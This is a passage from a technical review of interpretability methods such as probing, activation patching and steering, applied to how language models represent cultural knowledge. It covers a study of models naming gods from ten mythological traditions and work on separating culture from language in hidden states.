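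A model may use a piece of information even if removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that produce the same behaviour, so when researchers block one, another may take over. The information may also remain in a form that no linear probe can detect.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures for any such intervention: completeness, or how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity, or how little it changes other properties. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. In BERT, no method did well on both measures at every layer, and methods that replaced a property's value, for instance singular with plural, were more reliable than methods that erased it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026)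 reports perfect completeness for a newer method on tests that include Llama 3 8B, but these tests, like those on BERT, concern grammar. Selectivity is harder to establish for culture because countries such as Indonesia and Canada differ in language, religion, climate and much else, and nobody has a full list of the properties an intervention should leave unchanged.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether statements are true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many separate features, to list the features the probe relied on most and the features the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Only two of the top 16 were on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features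 that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap was narrower, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Still, a probe that detects a culture well may rely largely on features that the model hardly uses.

### Activation patching

Researchers can also replace a state with one from another prompt. They run the model on the birthday scene in Indonesia and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Then they run the same scene set in Canada, put the saved state in the same place, and let the model finish. If it now advises the host to wait, the saved state was enough to change the advice.

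But a full hidden state contains more than the culture. Early in the prompt, it may contain little more than the word "Indonesia". At the last token and the last layer, it already determines the next word, so patching there copies the answer and is bound to succeed. A better donor would be a prompt about greetings in Indonesia, which mentions the country but contains no advice about presents.

Researchers can also patch a single direction $v$ and leave the rest of the state alone:

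$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along a direction can mislead, even though it looks more precise. Its toy network turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is always $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Patching from an input of 7 into an input of 3, along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, changes the state from $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(5, 2, 3)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 3 = 7$, so this direction seems to carry the input, although the network normally passes the input through the third number alone. The patch changes the output because it uses the difference in the first number to make the second number nonzero.

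Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in this toy example depend on the choice of coordinates, so their argument depends on their experiments with GPT-2 Small. They looked for the direction that determines which of two names the model writes. Patching a direction inside one MLP moved the model's preference 47% of the way to zero, the point where it would favour neither name, although patching the whole MLP had no useful effect. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept almost all of its effect in the same test. Researchers who patch a culture direction can run the same check, and they are less likely to be misled if the direction is in the residual stream.

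Patching can also create states that the model never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with states that fill a circle. Combining the horizontal position of a point on the right edge with the vertical position of a point on the top edge gives a point outside the circle. They found such divergence with three common methods in real models. This divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive and so seem to confirm a hypothesis. Training the intervention to stay close to natural states reduced the problem.

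*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, offers a simpler safeguard. It measures how far each patched state lies from the model's ordinary states and flags those that are both distant and have a large effect. Its default cut-off may treat ordinary states as distant, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even they lie far from the average on this measure.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states. Researchers usually obtain it as a difference of means, by averaging the states for prompts of one kind, such as scenes in Indonesia, and subtracting the average for another, such as scenes in Canada:

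$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If adding $v$ makes the model recommend waiting and subtracting it makes the model recommend opening the present, the direction can control the advice. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction to produce its advice without steering.

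*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same hidden states as steering. A model has a finite number of possible prompts, while hidden states vary continuously, so nearly any small change to a hidden state produces one that no prompt can match exactly. The steered state could still be very close to a natural one. However, Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models and found none that came close. This search result is a stronger reason than the proof to doubt that steered behaviour is a guide to normal behaviour.

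If steering with a vector $v$ works, other vectors would work too. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding anything to $v$ that later layers ignore leaves the output unchanged. They also computed directions for traits such as politeness by two different methods, and the directions often had little in common but similar effects on the text. In one case they pointed in roughly opposite directions, so neither may have changed the text very much. The mathematical point still holds, so successful steering cannot identify a unique direction for Indonesia.

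Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an account of what steering does in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They describe a model as weighing a concept $c$ against its alternative $c'$, given a prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Steering changes the first term on the right, the starting odds, while examples in the prompt add evidence through the second. The equation predicted how often Llama 3.1 8B would answer in line with personas such as a narcissist, at steering strengths not used to fit it. These predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. If culture works the same way, steering towards Indonesia would make the model assume an Indonesian setting, and its advice would come from what it already associates with Indonesia rather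 than from customs contained in the steering direction.

Steering also fails fairly often, even when a probe can decode the property well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to correct medical errors with steering and found no correlation between the probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the activation differences between individual pairs of prompts point in similar directions. Researchers can check this before they steer, and the check is also useful for studying how a model represents culture. If the difference between Indonesia and Canada points one way for presents and another way for greetings, it is unlikely to be a single representation of how the countries differ.

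### What each method can contribute to the four tests

Applied to the gift custom, the methods could give the following evidence.

| Test | Result that would count | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A probe on scenes that name no country clearly beats classifiers that see only the text | Whether the model uses the difference |
| Generality | The same probe works on greetings and on Indonesian prompts without retraining, or a direction from food questions changes advice about presents | Whether more than a label for the country has carried over |
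| Use | Patching or steering from Indonesia to Canada changes the advice to opening the present, while answers to arithmetic questions stay the same | Whether the model reaches such states by itself |
| Checking | None from a single method | Whether the model would reject a false custom |

Representational similarity analysis gives evidence about separation. When it compares a model's representations with survey values, it also gives evidence about the part of generality that links facts to values. The logit lens is mainly useful for timing. For example, it can show that the right advice ranked first at one layer but not at a later one.

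Testing whether a model uses what it knows takes more than one method, because a model can represent a claim as false and still go along with it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe identified the truth from a model's hidden states with perfect accuracy, yet in two sets of trials, small amounts of steering along the probe's direction did not change how often the model answered truthfully. Researchers could give a model prompts containing true and false customs before and after ablating its knowledge about Indonesia. If the model had been relying on that knowledge, it should stop objecting to the false claim that Indonesians open presents immediately, but still object to false claims about Canada.

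## Naming the gods of ten traditions: culture encoded but the name not produced

Open models reliably name Zeus when asked about Greek myth, but they are much less reliable on the gods of Finland, Egypt or China. In August 2026, Chelombitko and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters to see whether models fail to represent the traditions as different, or represent the difference but still fail to write the right name. They concluded that the models represent the difference but lose it at readout, the final step that turns hidden states into words. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, that models recognise many names they don't produce.

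### The names and the prompts

The study uses a grid of 27 roles in ten traditions, or 270 entries. The roles come from the folklorist Stith Thompson's catalogue of recurring elements in folk tales. The smith of the gods, for example, is Hephaestus in Greek myth, Vulcan in Roman, Ilmarinen in Finnish and Ptah in Egyptian. Because the grid uses the same roles for every tradition, a classifier can't identify the tradition from the topic. Four entries, such as the Japanese survivor of a great flood, have no answer, and Chelombitko and colleagues left them out when scoring the models' output.

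They gave each model sentences such as "Ilmarinen embodies the role of smith of the gods", which never name the tradition. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the god's name and trained a linear probe to classify these averages into the ten traditions. For comparison, they trained a classifier only on the letter sequences in the names. To measure output, they asked each model for the name in five different wordings, for example the name of the smith of the gods in Finnish mythology. They counted an entry as correct if at least three of the five answers contained the name or something very close to it.

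Writing a name is harder than sorting names into ten groups, so Chelombitko and colleagues added a control in which the model chooses from a list of ten names for the same role, one from each tradition. Chance accuracy is 10%, the same as for the probe.

| Model | Probe | Choosing the name | Writing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 88% | 95% | 35% |
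| Gemma 4 E2B | 61% | 41% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Mean of all 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% |

The models encode more about a name's origin than its spelling reveals. The letter classifier scored 60%, 19 points below the average probe, and the probe's lead was statistically significant in every model except Gemma 4 E2B. Some names recur in the grid, as Loki does in three Norse roles, so a name can appear in both training and testing, but this helps the letter classifier too. Reporting the best layer inflated the scores only a little. With shuffled labels, the best layer reached only 12% to 15%. Probes on the states before the first layer averaged 53%, so the models' processing added about 25 points.

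### Recognition and recall

In the probe's sentence, the name comes before the role. Attention in these models brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the role can't affect the hidden states over the name. If a probe decodes "Ukrainian", the study's label for East Slavic myth, from the name Perun, the model has already retrieved the fact that Perun is a Slavic god. The written question requires the model to retrieve a name from a tradition and a role. The study therefore compares the retrieval of two different facts, rather than a stored representation with its readout.

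Psychologists distinguish recognition, identifying something when it is presented, from recall, producing it in answer to a question. Someone may recognise Ilmarinen as a figure from Finnish myth and still be unable to name the Finnish smith god. The probe and the choice test both supply the name, so they measure something close to recognition, and only the written question measures recall.

The choice test shows that task format explains much of the gap between the probe and the written answers. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute the remaining 41 points, from 67% on the choice test to 26% in written answers, to a failure during generation. But usually only one name on the list belongs to the tradition in the question, so a model can pick Ilmarinen because he is the only Finnish figure, without having learned that he is a smith. Chelombitko and colleagues report that wrong written answers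 are often figures from the right tradition, which is also what we would expect if the model had not learned the figures' roles. A list of ten Finnish names would directly test whether it had.

Part of the gap also comes from the answer key. It lists Baldr as the Norse sun god and Apollo as the Greek one, so a model that writes Sól or Helios gets no credit. In the choice test, the same model would probably pick Baldr, the only Norse name available. For the role "Transformation: man to bird", the key lists Ceyx for Greek myth and Odin for Norse, and it lists the Egyptian thief of fire as "Prometheus-equivalent". The choice test left out three entries whose answers were descriptive phrases, but the writing test kept them. These problems probably don't account for most of the 41-point gap, but they lower the writing score far more than the choice score.

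### The probe is not a ceiling

The two largest Gemma 4 models chose correctly 95% and 96% of the time, while the probe scored 69% on both. Both Qwen 3.6 models also did better at choosing than the probe did. The probe therefore missed a good deal of what these models had learned about the names. These results don't fit the idea that models lose information at each step from representation to choosing to writing, because then no model should choose more accurately than the probe.

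One likely reason is that each probe had only about 216 training examples. On Gemma 4 31B, accuracy rose from 62% with three quarters of the data to 69% with all of it, and would probably have kept rising with more, although Chelombitko and colleagues say it levelled off. A model choosing from a list can also see all ten names together and rule some out. The probe's 79% is therefore a lower limit on what the models encode about the names, and subtracting the writing score from it doesn't measure how much of that information they lose when writing the name.

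### Evidence that models fail to recall what they have learned

Other research on factual questions gives Chelombitko and colleagues some support. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered without reasoning first.

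Question order also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder when models chose from options. Order may also affect how well models name the gods. A typical text introduces Perun and then explains that he is the Slavic god of thunder. This order helps the probe, but the written question reverses it.

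With reasoning on, the reasoning models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Chelombitko and colleagues turned reasoning off in the Qwen 3.6 models, so the 26% may understate what models can recall with it on.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A model given "P" for a city can guess Paris without having learned the fact, so they also compared the correct start with a wrong one of the same type that the model had rated about equally likely. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. This is modest evidence of recognition, and many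 errors remained even with the cue. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

Recall failures therefore exist and probably explain some of the missing gods, but a gap between choosing and writing doesn't establish how many. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports an even larger gap. GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87% of the questions but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open answers. The paper concludes nearly the opposite, that multiple-choice questions reward pattern matching and so overstate what a model has learned about a culture. A full explanation is also a much higher standard than a correct option. For the gods, giving a model the first token of "Ilmarinen", and matched wrong starts for comparison, would help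 separate names it can't retrieve from names it never learned.

### The four-cell table

Chelombitko and colleagues also sorted every entry by whether the probe identified the tradition and whether the model wrote the name. In all 18 models, the largest group was the entries for which the probe identified the tradition but the model did not write the name. This group made up 51% to 76% of the entries, with an average of 65%. They call these entries "DecodingSuppressed", which implies that something in the model held the answer back.

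However, the cell would be large even if the two successes had nothing to do with each other. In that case, its expected share for a model is

$$p\,(1-w)$$

where $p$ is the probe's success rate and $w$ is the share of names the model writes. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66. The same calculation for all 18 models gives an average of 0.58, with a range from 0.39 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.72 for Llama 3.2 1B.

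The reported 65% is a little higher than 58%, but the comparison needs correcting because the average shares in the table imply that the models wrote only about 17% of the names, not 26%. The table probably uses a different scoring of the answers. At 17%, the expected shares match the reported ones.

| Outcome | Reported | Expected if unrelated, writing 26% | Expected if unrelated, writing 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
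| Probe right, name not written | 65% | 58% | 65% |
| Probe wrong, name not written | 18% | 16% | 18% |
| Name written, probe right or wrong | 17% | 26% | 17% |

On average, the models wrote about one name in six, whether or not the probe had identified the name's tradition. If writing a name depended on the information that the probe reads, the models should have written a larger share of the names that the probe got right. Individual models could still show a link that the averages hide. But the table adds almost no information beyond the two success rates it combines, and it gives no evidence that the models suppress answers.

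The paper's claim that models replace less familiar gods with those of dominant traditions also has weak support. A model that consistently replaced Ukko, the Finnish thunder god, with Zeus would repeat the same wrong answer, but when a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its answers agreed on their first word only 1.1% of the time. In the choice test, 49% of the errors on Roman entries went to the Greek name for the same role, compared with 11% if errors had spread evenly. But five of the 27 roles have the same name in both traditions, such as Apollo and Prometheus, so some of these errors are hard to interpret.

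### Late layers settle the answer

The probe's best layer varied across models, from the third in one Gemma model to the thirty-seventh in the largest Yi model. The logit lens, which Chelombitko and colleagues applied to the questions, gave more uniform results. The first token of the right name became the top prediction for at least 5% of entries only in the last 12% of layers, and most models did not reach 25% at any layer. The lens can miss information in earlier layers, but its results give no sign that the right name usually emerges there and then disappears. A probe trained to identify the right name from the states at the end of the question would be a better test of readout.

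For activation patching, the researchers paired questions about the same role in two traditions. They moved the hidden state from the first question into the second and checked whether the model now preferred the first tradition's name to the second's. Patching made no difference in the first third of the layers. At the best layer, which was typically 89% of the way through the network, the models preferred the first tradition's name in 40% to 90% of pairs. The median was 75%, or 55 points more than without patching. These figures cover 17 models and exclude Qwen 3.6 27B, because its chat format interfered with patching. The researchers estimated its result from the logit lens instead.

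This is causal evidence that the late states determine which tradition's name a model ranks higher. But patching so late mostly copies the answer, and in six models the effect peaked at the last layer. The test also compares only two names, and a model can rank Ukko above Zeus but write something else. With 20 pairs per model and measurements at every fourth layer, the depths and rates are rough. Patching shows the layer where a model's answer is fixed, which can be late even for a fact the model never learned.

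### Larger models and other languages

Larger models wrote more names, and the gap between probing and writing shrank in every model family with several sizes, falling from 70 points to 63 in the Llama family. The gap between choosing and writing grew from 14 points in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 52 in the largest, and from 29 to 57 in the Yi models. Scale seems to have improved recognition faster than recall. Calderon and colleagues found something similar in the Gemma 3 family, where larger models encoded many more facts but a larger share of their errors came from failed recall.

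Chelombitko and colleagues also asked the questions in a modern language associated with each tradition, such as Finnish for Finnish myth, Italian for Roman and Arabic for Egyptian. Scores were higher in English by 24 points for Greek names and 18 for Egyptian ones. They were higher in the associated language by 7 points for Chinese names and 6 for Finnish ones. For Mesopotamian names, both sets of questions were in English, and the scores still differed by 4 points. Wording alone could therefore explain much of the small advantage for Chinese and Finnish. Scoring may have contributed to the Greek result, because the answer list uses ancient Greek spellings while the questions were in Modern Greek, in which Zeus is called Dias.

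Success on one wording of a question correlated at 0.57 with success on another wording in the same language, but at only 0.29 with a wording in the other language. Counting a name as correct if the model wrote it reliably in either language raised the average from 26% to 34%. To check whether asking more often explained the increase, the researchers gave 12 models ten English wordings. These produced at least one correct answer for 45% of entries, compared with 50% for five wordings in each language.

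This is the study's best evidence for failed recall, because a model that reliably writes a name in Finnish but not in English must have learned the name. Chelombitko and colleagues infer that the language of the prompt controls which parts of a shared representation a model can read out. But the results would look much the same if models had instead learned some names from Finnish text and others from English text, and stored them separately.

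### How the study fares on the four tests

The study passes the separation test for 17 of the 18 models, since the probe clearly beats a classifier that sees only the letters, but a memorised list of gods and their traditions would be enough to pass. The evidence on generality is thin because, although the probe works across many roles and on names it has not seen, all the roles and names belong to mythology, the probe sentences are all in English, and nothing links the names to norms or values.

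Patching is partial evidence of use, because changing the late states changes which name a model prefers. It does not show that models use the difference the probe found, because Chelombitko and colleagues measured that difference in other sentences and at other tokens. The study did not test checking, since no prompt contained a false claim, such as that Perun is a Finnish god. It is good evidence that models have cultural knowledge they can't always recall, but little evidence for or against cultural understanding.

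## Telling culture apart from language inside a model

Much of the writing about Indonesian customs is in Indonesian, so a model learns the customs and the language from the same text. If its hidden states differ between Indonesian and Canadian material, the cause may be language rather than culture. This is the main rival explanation for a "culture" signal, because models represent languages clearly. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) compares 28 pairs of languages in three models and finds a stable direction for language identity in the hidden states.

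The problem is easier to see if we split the average hidden state for text in language $L$ about culture $C$ into parts:

$$h_{L,C} = \mu + a_L + b_C + c_{L,C}$$

Here $\mu$ is common to all texts, $a_L$ is the effect of the language, and $b_C$ is the part of the culture's effect that is the same in every language. The last term, $c_{L,C}$, covers anything that depends on the combination of language and culture, such as a custom that the model can retrieve only in Indonesian. Comparing Indonesian text about Indonesia with English text about Canada gives only the total difference. We can't use more data of the same kind to work out how much of that difference comes from language and how much from culture.

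Language is also a poor substitute for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

### Neurons that fire for one culture

Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to find the neurons for each culture and then subtract the ones that belong to its language. They compiled MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets with 85.2 million tokens from six cultures, each paired with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. MUREL contains proverbs, social norms, fairy tales, slang, dialect, and survey answers rewritten as statements, such as the German for "Family is important in my life".

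For each MLP neuron, they measured $q_m$, the share of tokens from culture $m$ on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They divided each share by the sum over all six cultures to get $q'_m$, and computed an entropy score called CAPE (culture activation probability entropy):

$$\mathrm{CAPE} = -\sum_{m} q'_m \log q'_m$$

A neuron that fires equally often for all six cultures has the highest possible score, $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. One that fires on 30% of Danish tokens and 2% of the tokens from each other culture scores about 0.96. Namazifard and Galke Poech kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They used the same method on Wikipedia text to find language neurons, then removed from each culture's set any neurons that were also in the set for its language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they call these "pure" culture neurons.

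To test the culture neurons, the researchers set them to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing only the pure culture neurons raised perplexity 76.3% as much as removing all the culture neurons. Text from other cultures became only slightly harder to predict, and removing random neurons made almost no difference. Most of the culture neurons were in the upper layers. The preprint concludes that researchers can alter culture neurons independently of language neurons, while the published abstract says "largely independently".

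Many of the neurons left after the subtraction probably still respond to language. Wikipedia contains little slang, dialogue or verse, while MUREL has plenty. A neuron that responds to informal Danish could therefore miss the cut-off for language neurons but meet the one for culture neurons, and so count as pure culture. Removing it would make Danish dialogue harder to predict, which would count as evidence in the perplexity test that the neuron handles culture. The cut-offs cause a similar problem, because a neuron just inside the lowest 1% on one score and just outside it on the other also counts as pure.

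Namazifard and Galke Poech also found no neurons common to all six cultures and took this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But the score selects neurons that fire for few cultures, so it would exclude a neuron that handles cultural differences in general.

### The entropy score without language differences

If the entropy score mostly detects language, it should find much less when every prompt is in English. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They tested three models that process both images and text, using English multiple-choice questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups. They selected neurons for each culture using half of the questions, set those neurons to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half.

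The neurons selected by the entropy score were barely specific to a culture. In one model, removing the neurons selected for a culture lowered accuracy by 4.43 points on that culture and 4.44 points on the others. In the other two models, the two drops differed by 0.05 and 0.38 points. A second score, which measures how much more often a neuron fires for its top culture than for the runner-up, worked better. Removing the neurons it selected lowered accuracy on the target culture by 4.9 and 3.6 points more than on others in two models, and by 0.8 points more in the third.

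Some neurons therefore matter more for one culture than for others even when the language stays the same, but the entropy score is bad at finding them. This makes it more likely that its success on MUREL came from language. The two tests differ in other ways, though. Zhao and colleagues used pictures and measured accuracy, and their version of the entropy score could assign the same neuron to several cultures, which makes the results harder to compare.

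The location of the MUREL study's culture neurons also suggests a language signal. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, reports earlier findings that hidden states become centred on English in the middle layers and return to the prompt's language in later ones. Neurons left over from language processing would then be common in the upper layers, where the MUREL study found its culture neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues, who selected neurons by their effect on answers to English questions, found culture neurons mostly in shallow to middle layers. They also object to counting how often neurons fire, because a text about a culture expresses its language in nearly every token but the culture in only some.

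### Paths that change with the language

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied language and country separately. They turned 50 BLEnD questions into unfinished statements, such as one about the most famous football player in the UK, and had the small model Gemma 2 2B complete them. They wrote the statements about each of seven countries in all seven countries' languages, counting US and UK English, the Spanish of Spain and Mexico, and the Korean of South and North Korea as separate languages. This gave 49 sets of statements.

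For each set they traced the model's internal path with transcoders, tools that approximate each MLP by a large number of separate features. A path records how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. After scaling the weights of each path to add up to 1, they measured the overlap of two paths $p$ and $q$ over all connections $e$:

$$J = \frac{\sum_e \min(p_e, q_e)}{\sum_e \max(p_e, q_e)}$$

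Identical paths score 1, and paths with no connections in common score 0.

| What stays the same | What changes | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| US English | Country, from the US to the UK | 0.56 |
| US English | Country, from the US to China | 0.19 |
| Questions about China | Language, from US English to UK English | 0.89 |
| Questions about China | Language, from US English to Chinese | 0.02 |

When the country changed but the language stayed the same, the paths overlapped by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 when the language changed to an unrelated one. Cho and colleagues conclude that the language of a question affects the path more than the culture does, and that models store cultural understanding mainly in paths that depend on the language.

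The first conclusion is true of these prompts but almost unavoidable, because changing the country replaces one name in the statement while changing the language replaces every word. Features that respond to particular words would produce this result even in a model with a detailed representation of each culture that is shared across languages. Cho and colleagues report no surface baseline, such as how many tokens two statements have in common. Their 49 sets would also allow a fairer comparison. If part of the path represents China in every language, English and Chinese questions about China should overlap more than English questions about China and Chinese questions about Spain.

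### Why the two Koreas look different

South and North Korea were an exception. The model's paths for questions about the two countries overlapped by 0.44 to 0.57 in English, Spanish and Chinese, but by only 0.10 in South Korean and 0.04 in North Korean. For questions about the same country, the paths for the South and North Korean versions overlapped by 0.06 to 0.38, compared with at least 0.66 for the two Spanish versions. Cho and colleagues suggest that the paths reflect the political situation of the two countries, but leave the cause open.

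The length of the countries' names may explain much of this. Questions about countries with two-word names in English (South Korea, North Korea, "the US" and "the UK") overlap with one another by 0.30 to 0.56, and questions about those with one-word names (Spain, Mexico and China) by 0.43 to 0.54. Between the two groups, the overlap is only 0.15 to 0.19, so Mexico comes out closer to China than to the United States. A two-word name shifts every later word by one position, which would lower the overlap if the paths depend on word position.

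The South Korean questions divide in a similar way. North Korea, the US, the UK and China usually have two-syllable names in Korean, and they overlap by 0.35 to 0.59. South Korea, whose formal name is longer, overlaps with Spain and Mexico, which also have longer names. The two Koreas are therefore in different groups, and their low overlap of 0.10 is typical of such pairs. Vocabulary probably matters too, because the South and North Korean versions overlap least for questions about Spain and Mexico, which have different names in the North.

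### Better answers when language and culture match

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked at whether asking in a culture's own language improves the answers. They extended BLEnD to 9,500 short-answer questions in seven languages and tested eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on questions like the age at which children start preschool show the pattern:

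| Language of the question | About the US | About China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 70 |
| Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Switching to Chinese raised Claude's score on Chinese culture by 6 points and lowered its score on American culture by 1, so the gain doesn't come from Claude being better at Chinese in general. This effect is part of $c_{L,C}$ in the equation above. On average, the eight models scored 8.8 points higher on Chinese culture when asked in Chinese and 15.7 points higher on Indonesian culture when asked in Indonesian. Scores on Iranian culture were 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English, which Ying and colleagues attribute to some models having little or no Persian training data.

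Part of the gain may come from the scoring. BLEnD's annotators answered in their own languages, and the English versions are translations. An Indonesian snack may have one usual name in Indonesian but several spellings or descriptions in English, and the English answer list may not include them all.

To look for a cause inside the models, Ying and colleagues recorded the five most active neurons in each layer while Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B wrote their answers. For each question, they calculated the share of neurons active in language $i$ that were not active when the model answered the same question in English:

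$$p = \frac{|N_i \setminus N_{\mathrm{en}}|}{|N_i|}$$

When matching helped, this share was generally higher for questions about the language's own culture than for questions about the US, and it was lower when matching did not help, as with Sundanese. Spanish did not fit the pattern, possibly because it resembles English and shares more neurons with it.

Ying and colleagues infer that these extra neurons give the model access to knowledge it can't fully reach in English. But giving a different answer could also be what activates the extra neurons. They recorded neuron activity while the model was answering, and a model that answers differently in Chinese than in English would probably activate different neurons because it is writing about something else. Such differences should be more common on questions about China, where the model scores differently in the two languages. Comparing only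 questions that the model answers identically in both languages would help rule this out.

Asking a model questions in a country's own language doesn't seem to bring its answers closer to that country's values. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered agreement with the surveys by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made the answers for countries that share a language more alike. This would happen if Arabic mainly brought up a general picture of Arab countries. But most of the models are weaker in these languages, and Zahraei and colleagues say they can't tell which caused the drop.

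### Steering with language vectors

If a language gives a model access to knowledge about its culture, adding that language's direction to the hidden states might give the model the same access when a question is in English. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea for a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem. The task used an extended version of BLEnD, and its multiple-choice questions were in English.

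They computed each vector as the difference between the mean for 1,000 sentences in the target language and the mean for sentences in other languages. The sentences came from FLORES, which contains the same sentences translated into many languages. This is a good choice because the vectors should encode the language and very little about the culture. They added the vector at layer 26 of Qwen2.5 72B.

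The system scored 86.96% and came 7th out of 17 teams, while the winner scored 96.78%. Almost all of the system's score came from the model and the prompt, which named the region. In later tests on several models, steering added less than 0.5 points on average and at most 1.5 points for any pair of language and region, and it lowered the scores of some pairs. Random vectors of the same length had effects close to zero, so the language vectors did have an effect, but they did not reliably improve scores.

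These gains are far smaller than the 8.8 and 15.7 points that Ying and colleagues found, which suggests that the language direction alone doesn't bring out much cultural knowledge. The comparison is rough, since choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer and leaves less room for improvement. Some vectors were also a poor fit. Algerian Arabic got a vector from Kabyle, a Berber language, and Singapore's Chinese got one from Malay. Spain, Mexico and Ecuador shared a single Spanish vector, which could not have helped the model distinguish between them. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports a direction that makes answers more local whatever the language, which would be better evidence about culture.

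### Whether the neuron and path studies conflict

The MUREL study concludes that culture is largely separable from language, and the path study that language dominates. They measure different things, however.

| | Culture neurons | Path overlap |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measured | How often single neurons fire across millions of tokens | The whole path behind an answer |
| What they varied | Culture and language together | One at a time |
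| Main finding | Over half of the culture neurons are not among the language neurons | Paths share far more within a language than across languages |
| Main alternative explanation | Genre and register | Number of words changed |

Both findings could be true of the same model. Since the weights of each path add up to 1, two paths with an overlap of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their weight. They share about 4% at an overlap of 0.02 and about 72% at 0.56. A small group of neurons could represent China in every language and fit easily within that 4%, while the rest of the path processed Chinese or English words.

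But neither study shows that such a group exists. Namazifard and Galke Poech changed the language whenever they changed the culture, and Cho and colleagues didn't test whether the small shared part is related to the country.

### One language with several cultures, and one culture in several languages

A clean separation starts with several cultures in one language. For Mexico and Spain in Spanish, the difference between the hidden states is

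$$h_{\mathrm{es},\mathrm{MX}} - h_{\mathrm{es},\mathrm{ES}} = (b_{\mathrm{MX}} - b_{\mathrm{ES}}) + (c_{\mathrm{es},\mathrm{MX}} - c_{\mathrm{es},\mathrm{ES}})$$

The language term $a_L$ cancels out. The remaining difference could still be specific to Spanish, so researchers need to repeat the comparison with the same scenes in English and Indonesian. If the difference points in the same direction in all three languages, it comes mostly from $b_C$.

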